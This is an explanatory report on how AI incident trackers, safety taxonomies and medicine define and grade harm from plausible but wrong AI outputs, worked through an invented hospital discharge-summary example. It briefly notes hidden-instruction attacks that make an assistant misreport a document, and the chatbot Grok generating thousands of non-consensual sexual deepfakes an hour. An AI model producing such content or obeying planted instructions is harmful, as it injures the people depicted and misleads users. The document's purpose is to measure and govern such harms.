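# Defining and grading incidents when an AI output is plausible but wrong

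## Why plausible errors are hard to count as incidents

A plausible error is an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is wrong but gives the reader no sign of it. Examples include a false answer, a summary that omits the most important point, and a note with the wrong date. Many such errors come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, which write true and false statements in the same style. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes their medical text as fluent, plausible in context and often indistinguishable from an expert's.

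A tool that summarizes patients' charts described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the correct word was "moderate". *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which gathered comments from ten physicians using the tool, gives this as an example of an error that could lead a doctor toward the wrong treatment. Both words are common in heart patients' charts, so only someone who checks the original notes can detect the error.

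Organizations that want to learn from mistakes usually run an incident system, with a channel for reports, a rule about which events to report, a severity scale, and people who read the reports and act on them. Most of these systems depend on someone noticing an event and deciding to report it. According to the World Health Organization's guidance, *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), the core data of many hospital systems are the initial reports that staff make. A plausible error looks correct, so staff often don't notice that there is anything to report.

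### Crashes, refusals and attacks

Software incident response developed around failures that set off alarms. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studies the software that passes requests between applications and language models, and divides its failures into loud and silent. A loud failure produces an error code, a crashed process or a rejected request. This sets off an alarm, and the usual routine of tracing the cause, repair and review works well. A silent failure returns the standard success code and passes every health check while the content is corrupt. The catalog has only five cases, two of them silent, and all five concern this connecting software rather than the model's own statements. The distinction still applies to those statements, because a server can be working normally when it delivers a false one.

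Refusals are easier to deal with than plausible errors. A needless refusal can do harm, but the user can see that the answer is missing and look elsewhere.

A deliberate attack can produce text that looks exactly like a plausible error. For example, someone might hide instructions in a document so that an assistant misreports it. The two call for different responses because an attack has an adversary to shut out, whereas plausible errors arise in ordinary use, with everyone acting in good faith.

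Plausible errors also include more than "hallucinations", the usual name for content that a model invents. The ten physicians commented on missing or confusing information more often than on invented content. Omissions may be harder to catch than inventions because there is no false sentence for a reader to doubt.

### Silent, diffuse and late

Three separate difficulties keep plausible errors out of incident systems, and a remedy for one may do little for the others.

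A silent error is one that triggers no alarm and that nobody has noticed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 of them as failing in some way. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failures, while 12% were plainly visible and the rest were mixed. Users who gave no sign may still have noticed the problem. Most of the conversations consisted of a single request, so the user had no later turn to complain in, and the invisible share falls to 50% among longer conversations. The pattern closest to a plausible error is the "confidence trap", where the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure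 rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, though no user was there to react to the new answers.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 verifiable, public AI incidents and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them. People discovered those failures through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The collection favors cases with documented harm, so it leaves out errors that nobody found.

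Active detection can find errors that nobody reports, because it means deliberately looking for them, for instance by checking a sample of outputs against the records behind them. Passive reporting captures only the events that somebody chooses to report, and that willingness can fade. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a European university hospital tried with 28 physicians and then opened to the whole hospital, where 1,028 people used it over five months. Feedback fell once use became routine, so some errors that staff notice still never reach the organization.

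Diffuse harm is spread over many people or uses, and is small or invisible in each one. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested two models that are now old on 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries by the better model, GPT-4, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Yet the average error scored 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three errors reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm. A nurse or doctor who considered any one of these errors alone would reasonably decide that it was not worth reporting. More checking will not help if the checkers dismiss each error as trivial. Somebody has to group similar errors and grade the group, which requires a rule for when many small events add up to a large one. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and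 Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts a "series of events" as a possible incident but does not specify how long the series must be.

Some plausible errors are found only long after someone has used the output. This can easily happen with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, because a wrong entry can stay in a medical record until someone has a reason to read it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found scribes making such mistakes. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and later found a fabricated claim of drug use in a medical letter. She could recognize it as false because it was about her.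 Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, reports that failures in an assistant he ran for his own use went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. By the time an error is found, the developer may have replaced the model, and the people who relied on the output may not remember doing so. A record made at the time helps if it covers the output, the model version that produced it and what the reader did with it.

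These difficulties often occur together, but one can occur without another. If a wrong dose kills one patient and nobody suspects the software, the error is silent but not diffuse. If a shop's chatbot gives a thousand customers the wrong opening hours, the error is diffuse, but the shop will hear about it the same day.

### From wrong output to recognized harm

An error has to pass through several stages before anyone can record it as an AI error that hurt somebody:

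1. The system produces a wrong output.
2. A reader accepts it.
3. A decision changes because of it.
4. Someone comes to harm.
5. Someone connects the harm to the output.

In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) describe a similar path for health care, starting one stage earlier, with weaknesses in the data or design, and ending at the harm. They stress that a model's error need not injure anyone, and they cite work in Kenya that shows how many errors can stop before the next stage. In 16 primary-care clinics, reviewers identified actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. It would be wrong to count the 115 as injuries,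 but the trial does not show that all 67 were harmless, since a two-week measure can miss slow or rare harm.

Whether a reader accepts an error depends a good deal on its form. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial in a children's emergency department where clinicians reviewed 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the chart did not support but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just seen the child will notice an extra claim more easily than a wrong expansion that appears where the right one should be. The numbers are small and come from one hospital, and reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential.

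The last stage, connecting an injury to the earlier error, is the easiest to overlook. Patients bleed, relapse and return to hospital for many reasons, and a doctor treating them has no particular reason to reread an old summary. If nobody makes the connection, the hospital may count the injury as a complication of the disease or the drug.

### The terms of counting

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. ACEM, the college for emergency doctors in Australia and New Zealand, gives the example of a defibrillator that staff take to an emergency and find broken, but do not end up needing.

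A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody caught it or by chance. WHO's narrower definition covers only incidents that did not reach the patient. Under ACEM's similar definition, connecting a bag of blood to the wrong patient is a near miss if staff notice before the infusion starts, but a "no harm incident" if the blood goes in and happens to be compatible. The difference between catching an error and being lucky matters because only a catch is evidence that a safeguard works. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* makes a related criticism, that WHO's classification does not separate events that carried no risk from events where a timely intervention prevented harm.

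An incident is an event that meets a given system's criteria for recording, and those criteria differ between systems. WHO's definition covers any deviation from usual care that either injures a patient or poses a risk of harm, including near misses and hazards. Perset and Aranda require actual harm and classify near misses as hazards. A wrong drug date that a pharmacist corrects in time is therefore an incident under WHO's definition and a hazard under theirs.

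Severity is how bad an event or flaw is on a stated scale, as distinct from how often it happens. A scale may grade the harm that occurred or the harm that could have occurred, and for a caught error the two can differ greatly. Pandey and Singh left severity out of their scheme because they think detectability almost entirely determines it. That may suit server faults but not AI text in general, where an error such as a wrong birth year in a quiz answer can go unnoticed forever and matter to nobody.

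A reporting threshold is the condition an event must meet before reporting it is required or allowed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and lists seven design choices for such systems, including how far a risk must have turned into harm and whether anyone enforces reporting.

Calculating a rate from a count of reports requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of uses or people that an error could have affected. Three reports in a hundred uses is a far higher rate than three in a million. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that passive reports about AI medical devices lack exposure figures.

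### An invented example

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge summaries. A patient's family doctor and pharmacist read the summary to learn what happened in hospital and what treatment should follow. Over seven months the assistant drafts 12,000 summaries, and in 60 of them, or 1 in 200, it gives a date for stopping a blood thinner that is three months too late. An audit at the end of that period finds the pattern.

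| What followed from the wrong date | Summaries |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist corrected it before it affected the patient, and told nobody | 45 |
| It reached the patient and caused no injury | 12 |
| The patient needed extra blood tests | 2 |
| The patient bled and went into hospital | 1 |
| Total | 60 |

Doctors prescribe blood thinners for three months in some cases and six in others, so the later date looks as plausible as the correct one. The bleed isn't clear evidence of an error in the summary either, because these drugs can cause bleeding even when the patient takes them correctly. The 45 corrected dates were not strictly silent errors, since the pharmacist saw each one, but the hospital learned no more from them than if nobody had noticed.

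Once the hospital knows the total number of summaries, it can calculate several error rates. One summary in 200 was wrong, one in 800 reached the patient with the wrong date, and one in 12,000 led to a bleed. A fairer denominator might be the number of summaries for patients who take blood thinners, which is smaller and which the hospital would have to look up.

An error rate of this order is realistic. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences that clinicians checked, though a rate per sentence does not translate directly into a rate per document. The example also does not imply that doctors would do better unaided. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of 1,294 discharge summaries from five London sites, in which 26.2% of AI drafts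 scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, against 45.1% of clinicians' own. But doctors working separately would probably make a variety of mistakes, while the assistant in the example made the same one 60 times.

That repetition makes the incidents hard to count, because the facts in the table are compatible with several totals. The audit found one pattern in one product, and one correction might end it, so it could count as a single incident. A hospital that counts injuries would record one for the bleed, or three if extra blood tests qualify. Someone who counts the patients put at risk would record 60, because each wrong date was in a different person's summary and could have hurt that person on its own. How severe the pattern was and which reporting threshold would have revealed it sooner are separate questions.

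## What AI incident trackers admit and how they grade harm

The 60 wrong dates in the hospital example could count as one incident, three, 60 or none, depending on who keeps the list. Three public trackers collect AI incidents from all industries. The AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes reports from anyone, and its editors decide which to include. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also accepts reports from the public. All three depend on public reports, many of them news stories, so they favor newsworthy events.

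### What each tracker admits

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives AIID's working definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. "Alleged" means that someone has claimed the harm, whether or not it has been proved. "Near harm" covers events where the AI would have hurt someone if the circumstances had been slightly different. The paper's example is a report of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

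The OECD's definition is narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set it beside the others. An incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
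- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The harm must have already happened, so a near miss does not qualify. The word "indirectly" helps include plausible errors, though, since they cause harm only when a reader acts on them.

AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues also quote, requires a "sudden" event that has become public, amounts to a disruption, a loss or some kind of crisis, and "causes or potentially causes harm". Like AIID's, it includes potential harm, but its other conditions fit plausible errors poorly. An assistant that gets one date in 200 wrong throughout its use produces no sudden event, and if a hospital finds the fault and quietly corrects it, there is no public event either.

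The date that a pharmacist corrected in time is a hazard in the OECD's terms. AIID could include it as a near harm if somebody reported it, but AIAAIC could accept it only after it became public.

Anyone who combines the trackers has to settle these differences first. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclose about them, pools records from all three sources and applies a rule close to the OECD's. It keeps only records of harm that occurred and that the AI contributed to. This makes the records comparable but removes the near harms that AIID collected on purpose.

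### Issues and variants

Two years after AIID opened, its editors had a backlog of reports that they found informative but could not accept as incidents. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) responded with a second class of record, the "issue", for alleged harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". They took the idea from software security, which separates a known weakness in a program from an event in which private data leaks. They thought a lower class would also help if governments start to penalize companies for hiding incidents, because a company could disclose first and argue about the classification afterwards.

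In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues list some reports that did not qualify as incidents. One was a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy. The editors thought harm was inevitable, but it had not happened yet. Another covered research showing that small changes to street signs can fool image recognition, but nobody had yet exploited this weakness. An article about the danger of deepfakes (AI-made fake images, video or audio of real people) to internet relationships did not qualify because it described no specific case.

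The words "or be detected" widen the class beyond those examples to include harm that has already happened unnoticed, which a silent error can produce. An audit that found the hospital's wrong dates but had not yet connected any of them to an injury could go into AIID as an issue. The drawback is that issues then include both risks that have never hurt anyone and faults that may have been hurting people for months. Paeth and colleagues plan to align AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, but the two classes do not match exactly, because the OECD's hazards concern potential harm and an undetected injury is actual harm.

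McGregor, Paeth and Lam also introduced the "variant" for failures that repeat. In their example, AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints but had not yet admitted them to the database, because it knew of no Palestinian whom the systems had misidentified. If every misidentification then came to light, they write, the editors would soon be overwhelmed, because each new incident takes an editor's time and requires further classification. They therefore define a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. It gets a number after the main incident's number, so that people can still cite it separately.

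The variant rule was also meant for language models, which can produce thousands of unreported failures of the same type. Under this rule, one wrong stopping date that harmed a patient would be the incident, and the other 59 could be recorded as variants. The incident count would be one, but the record would still show how often the fault occurred, as long as someone entered the other 59.

That proviso is hard to meet for plausible errors. A variant must be linked to a known incident, and a silent error has none. Whoever files it also has to judge that the causes are the same, which is difficult from outside the company. Two wrong dates may come from the same flaw in a model, or one may come from the model and the other from a doctor's badly written note. The 45 dates that the pharmacist corrected meet the "similar harms" condition only if a near harm counts as similar to a bleed.

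### What the editors find difficult

After about seven years of this work, Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and described the types that gave them the most trouble. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm began to affect decisions. The end is also unclear because families went into debt and many children went into foster care. The editors also had to decide whether to record the whole affair as one incident or the harm to each family as a separate one.

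The editors also describe a problem they call multiplicity, in which a fixed system can fail many people in nearly the same way. The reports often contain too little technical detail to distinguish one failure from another. Paeth and colleagues mention crashes of the same model of car, gender bias in machine translation and false statements by language models. When a system has millions of monthly users, even a small probability of error can affect thousands of people. A tracker meant to record every instance of harm needs a way to handle this, but a few examples are enough for one that selects illustrative cases.

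AIID's editors concede that incidents are hardest to analyze or compare when the harm appears only in the aggregate. One record covers YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the editors included the case because they believed that polarizing political discourse harms society as a whole.

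All of these trackers lack some information. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that the person reporting can't get, such as a system's configuration, from facts that nobody can get because a company never kept the logs or somebody destroyed them. A legal duty to report would help only with the first kind. They place causation partly in the second, since establishing it requires knowing what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently.

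Sidhu and colleagues list several unsolved questions, including when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, and how to count harm that one model spreads over many people. *Whose Risks Count?* merges its records using a working definition, which treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident. Later lawsuits and recalls belong to that incident, while separate occurrences of the same kind count as separate incidents. A language model judges which records belong together and is instructed to keep them apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

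That precaution is sensible when the records are news stories about crashes and lawsuits. But when a fault runs through one hospital's summaries for seven months, the same rules allow it to be counted as one incident, because it looks like a continuous episode, or as 60, because it also looks like separate occurrences of the same kind.

### How plausible errors fare under these rules

A silent error that injures a patient meets the OECD's definition whether or not anyone finds out, because the definition depends only on what the AI led to. But the OECD's monitor cannot list an error nobody has discovered, because it starts from news stories. AIID cannot list it as an incident either, because its incidents require an allegation. AIID's issue class is the only partial exception among the three, since someone who knows that a system tends to make a certain error can report the tendency without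 naming a victim.

The definitions partly cover diffuse harm. The OECD's wording includes "a series of events" and harm to groups and communities, and AIID's editors accept harm to society. The difficulty is finding an event to record. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes "standing conditions", meaning ongoing, low-severity harms across a large population, with no clear onset, no resolution and no single incident to isolate. These are not hazards, because the harm is already happening. The paper's examples are psychological harm from chatbots and the slow erosion of reliable information. An assistant that steadily misstates a small share of dates would also fit the description if some of those errors cause harm.

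Trackers can admit errors found late more easily than the other two kinds. None of the definitions sets a time limit, so the woman who discovered a false claim of drug use in her medical letter could report it to AIID however long it had been there. Once discovered, it is a single error with a known victim and a document to prove it. The OECD's definition might be harder to meet, because someone would have to show that the false entry injured her health or violated her rights. Delay mainly reduces the quality of the record. A tracker may have to guess when the harm began, and if the developer has changed the model since, nobody may be able to reproduce the error.

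### The OECD's tiers

The OECD's scheme grades the severity of admitted events with five terms, and Perset and Aranda start by distinguishing actual from potential harm. The organization Globaia summarizes the tiers as follows.

| Term | Harm | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Potential | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
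| AI incident | Actual | An event that leads to one of the four kinds of harm |
| Serious AI incident | Actual | An incident whose harm is serious, which depends on the context |
| AI disaster | Actual | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and tests or exceeds its ability to cope |

The scheme usefully separates what happened from what could have happened. If a pharmacist catches an error that would probably have killed the patient, the event is a serious hazard, not an incident. Analysts can then leave it out of counts of deaths and injuries but still look it up when trying to prevent similar errors.

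The tiers are coarse, however, and "serious" has no numerical threshold. (The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition of a serious incident.) A disaster can be widespread and prolonged or local and immediate, so in principle the top tier can include harm that builds up slowly. But a disaster must first qualify as a serious incident, and the tiers include no rule for adding up thousands of slight harms until they count as one, so those harms remain below the "serious" tier.

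### The CSET framework

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, wrote a framework for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that breaks the question into parts. An AI harm needs four elements:

1. an entity, which can be a person, an organization, a place or a thing
2. a harm event or a harm issue that the entity experiences
3. a direct link from the harm to the behavior of the AI
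4. an AI system

The framework leaves the definition of AI to its users, but it requires that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behavior, even if the AI was not the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, even though the train ran on AI. They do count a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its model had difficulty classifying people who cross outside a crosswalk.

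In both accidents an investigator could work out what the machine did. A plausible error does harm through a reader who acts on it, so the investigator also has to ask what that reader would have done with a correct text. A doctor might have continued the blood thinner for six months anyway. Gomez and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem when they studied psychological harm from chatbots. They found that whether the harm would have occurred without the AI could not be determined for individual conversations.

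The framework also divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, is material, and a third party can observe it and later verify it. Intangible harm includes psychological harm, reputational damage, discrimination and loss of trust. If a child watches a violent video, an observer can see the video and perhaps the child's tears, but not the harm itself, which could occur without tears. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. One case that divided opinion was an AI camera at a Scottish soccer match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the effect on fans disappointment, while others might call it emotional distress.

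For AIID's records, CSET turned the framework into categories with definite limits. Any injury, even scraped skin, counts as tangible harm, and financial loss means being unable to keep, have or get something of monetary value. The annotators record three types of intangible harm: differential treatment, harm to rights or democratic norms, and detrimental content such as misinformation. Psychological harm and invasions of privacy are not among them. A false statement in a medical record could count as detrimental content, though the category seems better suited to material that people spread.

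How close an event came to causing harm also matters. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light. This is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, and a harm issue if the junction is empty, because the same failure could injure someone another time. The CSET version for AIID reserves "near miss" for cases where only randomness, luck or "atypical intervention" prevented harm. Checking prescriptions is an ordinary part of a pharmacist's work, so a date that a pharmacist corrects would arguably be a harm issue rather than a near miss.

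The annotators stopped distinguishing between events and issues for intangible harm because the reports rarely contained enough detail. This affects many plausible errors. If a reader believes an assistant's false account of a court case, the first harm is the false belief, and an annotator usually cannot tell from a news story whether anyone believed the account.

Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to future work. An earlier CSET taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database also hosts, graded severity from negligible to critical. Its levels cover both harm that occurred and harm that nearly occurred. "Moderate", for example, includes people who were injured and people who were "nearly injured". A patient who bled and a patient whose pharmacist prevented the bleeding could thus get the same grade. That may suit a team deciding which fault to fix first, but nobody could use the grades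 to count the people harmed.

### The MIT severity scale

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grades only incidents that AIID has admitted. It covers about 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes 13 categories of harm, each with five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Ten categories derive from CSET's work, and the initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

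A language model does the grading. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the original version worked. The model first reads the reports of an incident, summarizes them and lists the harms by category. In a second, separate request, it rates how severe those harms were. That request contains only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led the model to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision so a person can check it.

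This makes the grades less sensitive to a journalist's tone, but it means that a harm the first step overlooks gets no proper grade in the second. A harm that the articles omit cannot get one either. For a pilot with ten incidents, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), human reviewers likewise had to rely only on the reports and ignore anything else they knew. (On severity, several models agreed with the humans' consensus at least as well as the two humans had agreed with each other.)

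*Incident Tracker* (2025), a note on the June 2025 update, records a change in the scale from 0–10 to 1–5, with definitions meant to be less ambiguous. By June 2026, the tracker had three ratings for each category, which Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) describe in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. The ratings cover direct harm, indirect harm that follows from it, and harm that the grader infers from the information about the incident. Their data covered 1,498 incidents and ten categories, so each incident had 30 ratings. The inferred rating might capture harm from plausible errors, since a grader can use it for harm that a report implies but doesn't state.

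MIT's description of the 13 categories does not include the wording of the levels, but a closely related version is public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adapted the CSET framework and an earlier scale by Mylius for a survey of 272 experts. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, published the definitions for ten types of harm, though the tracker's own wording may differ. The table gives the levels for physical harm and financial loss, along with toxic or malicious content, which is the closest of the ten to epistemic harm.

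| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to $10,000 | None to moderately offensive content |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Highly offensive content to harmful misinformation affecting thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment to incitement to violence, affecting thousands |
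| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Large coordinated attacks to mass radicalization, such as nationwide disinformation |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |

The survey team first set the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. A trial run suggested that this was too low, since some estimates of current damage already exceeded it, so they raised it to $100 billion. That left a gap in the scale, and a loss of $50 billion now has no level.

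These levels suit large disasters better than ordinary plausible errors. A severe injury that the patient survives is "minor", and so is a loss of $900,000. The content column covers misinformation that reaches thousands of people, but the next level up concerns harassment and incitement, which an accidental wrong answer does not involve. A false answer to one person, with no other consequence, would presumably count as negligible. The tracker's separate category for epistemic harm, meaning harm to what people know or believe, could treat such errors differently, depending on how its levels are worded.

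The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that its "negligible" rating for a type of harm includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Voice-cloning fraud that injures nobody is therefore negligible for physical harm, and so is an incident in which someone scraped a knee. An injury that nobody connected to the AI also falls into this category because no report mentions it, so a large number of negligible ratings cannot show that AI errors are mostly harmless.

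The Initiative also states that the scale rates individual incidents and so does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as labor displacement. Suppose an assistant gives wrong tax advice that costs 40,000 people $60 each. Each loss is negligible if graded separately, but the $2.4 million total, graded as a single incident, is substantial, which is two levels higher. The grade therefore depends on how AIID's editors grouped the cases before the language model processed them.

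Grouping would not help in the same way with physical harm. The lowest level covers "none to minor injuries" and sets no limit on the number of people injured, so 40,000 people with a mild side effect could remain at the bottom of the scale. The number of people becomes a criterion only at the third level, which begins with a single death.

Gomez and colleagues found a related gap when they tested a procedure for escalating incidents to international attention, using MIT's severity levels. One of their ten cases was the chatbot Grok, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexual deepfakes an hour at its peak. They judged that a single image might score 2 or 3, while the millions of images together reached 4 or 5. Yet they also report that when they applied the numerical descriptions strictly, neither this case nor one on psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any single category.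 Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The two accounts of the deepfake case are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the higher grade required judgment beyond the written levels.

Combining the scores arithmetically would not solve this. Giudici and colleagues stress that the levels are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, and two level 2 scores do not add up to a level 4. Mylius adds that the scale does not treat equal levels in different categories as equally bad. In the survey version, a privacy breach that affects 1,000 people and interference in an election are both "minor". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are awkward, and ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression.

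### Causes and harms

The tracker also sorts incidents by cause. These categories don't measure harm, though they are easy to misread that way. Two discharge summaries can contain the same wrong date for the same technical reason, but one patient bleeds while the other's pharmacist corrects the error. The two cases should share a category of cause but get different grades for harm. Incidents with different causes can also do the same harm, as when a model's error and a deliberate fraud cost two people the same amount of money.

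One taxonomy of causes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what a system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. Because outsiders often have to guess, annotators mark each entry as "known" or "potential". MIT's simpler causal taxonomy classifies events by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they came before or after the system's release.

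Sources differ on whether MIT's domain taxonomy, which has seven domains such as misinformation and malicious actors, classifies harms or risks. Sidhu and colleagues group it with the taxonomies of harm. Mylius describes it as a list of types of risk, and added the severity scale because the domains had no category for physical injury, financial loss or property damage. His reading seems more useful for judging how bad an incident was, because "malicious actors" describes who was behind an event, and the event could be anything from a failed scam to a killing.

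Plausible errors can also fall into several domains. A wrong date in a summary could be classified as false or misleading information, overreliance on AI, or lack of capability or robustness, which belong to three different domains. In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, those domains contained 196, 42 and 314 incidents. Someone looking for plausible errors would have to search all 552, because the domain names do not separate a misleading summary from other failures.

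Trends in causes can mislead for the same reason. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, reports about systems that generate images, video or voices rose sharply and now make up around half of the total. That increase alone could lower the share of capability failures, even if their number and severity stayed the same.

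For diffuse harm, classification works best when related incidents are grouped before they are graded. Gomez and colleagues group incidents that share a root cause within a set period, then grade the group. In the hospital example, somebody would have to recognize that the 60 wrong dates came from one fault in one assistant before asking how much harm the fault did. Because 57 of the 60 involve no injury or extra treatment, a reviewer who grades each one first may set those 57 aside before anyone sees that they belong together.

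## How medicine grades errors and harm

The Index for Categorizing Medication Errors would grade all 60 wrong dates in the hospital example, including the 45 that a pharmacist corrected. A US body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), developed the index after seeing the need for a common scale in 1996. The table below follows the current version, from NCC MERP (2022).

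### How far a medication error traveled

| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances or events had the capacity to cause an error | No error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm that it did no harm, or treatment to prevent harm | Error, no harm |
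| E | The error may have contributed to or caused temporary harm that needed treatment | Error, harm |
| F | The error may have contributed to or caused temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or lengthened one | Error, harm |
| G | The error may have contributed to or caused permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive, such as CPR or a breathing tube | Error, harm |
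| I | The error may have contributed to or caused the patient's death | Error, death |

NCC MERP also publishes a flowchart of yes-or-no questions for choosing the letter. The grader first decides whether an error occurred (if not, the answer is A) and then whether it reached the patient (if not, B). If it did reach the patient and contributed to a death, it is an I. If the patient survived unharmed, the error is a D if it called for extra monitoring or preventive treatment, and otherwise a C. If the patient was harmed, the grader checks in order for life-sustaining treatment (H), permanent harm (G), and a hospital stay (F), and chooses E if none of these applies.

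Because the question about life-sustaining treatment comes before the one about permanent harm, a later letter does not always mean a worse outcome. A patient whose heart stops but who recovers completely is graded H, while one who permanently loses a kidney may be graded G.

In the hospital example, the 45 corrected dates are Bs and the 12 that reached the patient without injury are Cs. The two that led to extra blood tests are Ds if the tests found nothing wrong. The bleed is an F if the patient recovered and did not need life-sustaining treatment. If somebody had known beforehand that the assistant tended to get these dates wrong, they could have recorded that tendency as an A.

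NCC MERP therefore gives near misses, such as the pharmacist's catch, their own grade, B, and grades risks that have not yet produced an error as A. The OECD's tiers group both as hazards. The line between B and C roughly separates errors that somebody caught from errors that reached the patient but happened to cause no harm. One exception is a wrong prescription that the patient never collects, which is also a B though nobody caught it.

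The index does not grade the harm a near miss could have caused. A tenfold overdose of a heart drug and a slightly wrong dose of a vitamin both get a B if a pharmacist stops them. A hospital that wants to find its most dangerous near misses therefore needs a second grade for potential harm.

Two of the council's definitions suit plausible errors. First, an error of omission always counts as reaching the patient. If an AI summary leaves out a drug and the patient goes without it, the error is at least category C, even though the summary contains no false sentence. Second, the grader does not have to prove causation. NCC MERP earlier widened categories E to I to cover errors that "may have contributed to" harm, so a doctor who cannot tell whether the patient would have bled anyway can still grade the error F. The same doctor could not say that an AI harm took place under the CSET framework,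 which has a stricter test of causation.

### Harm that nobody can judge yet

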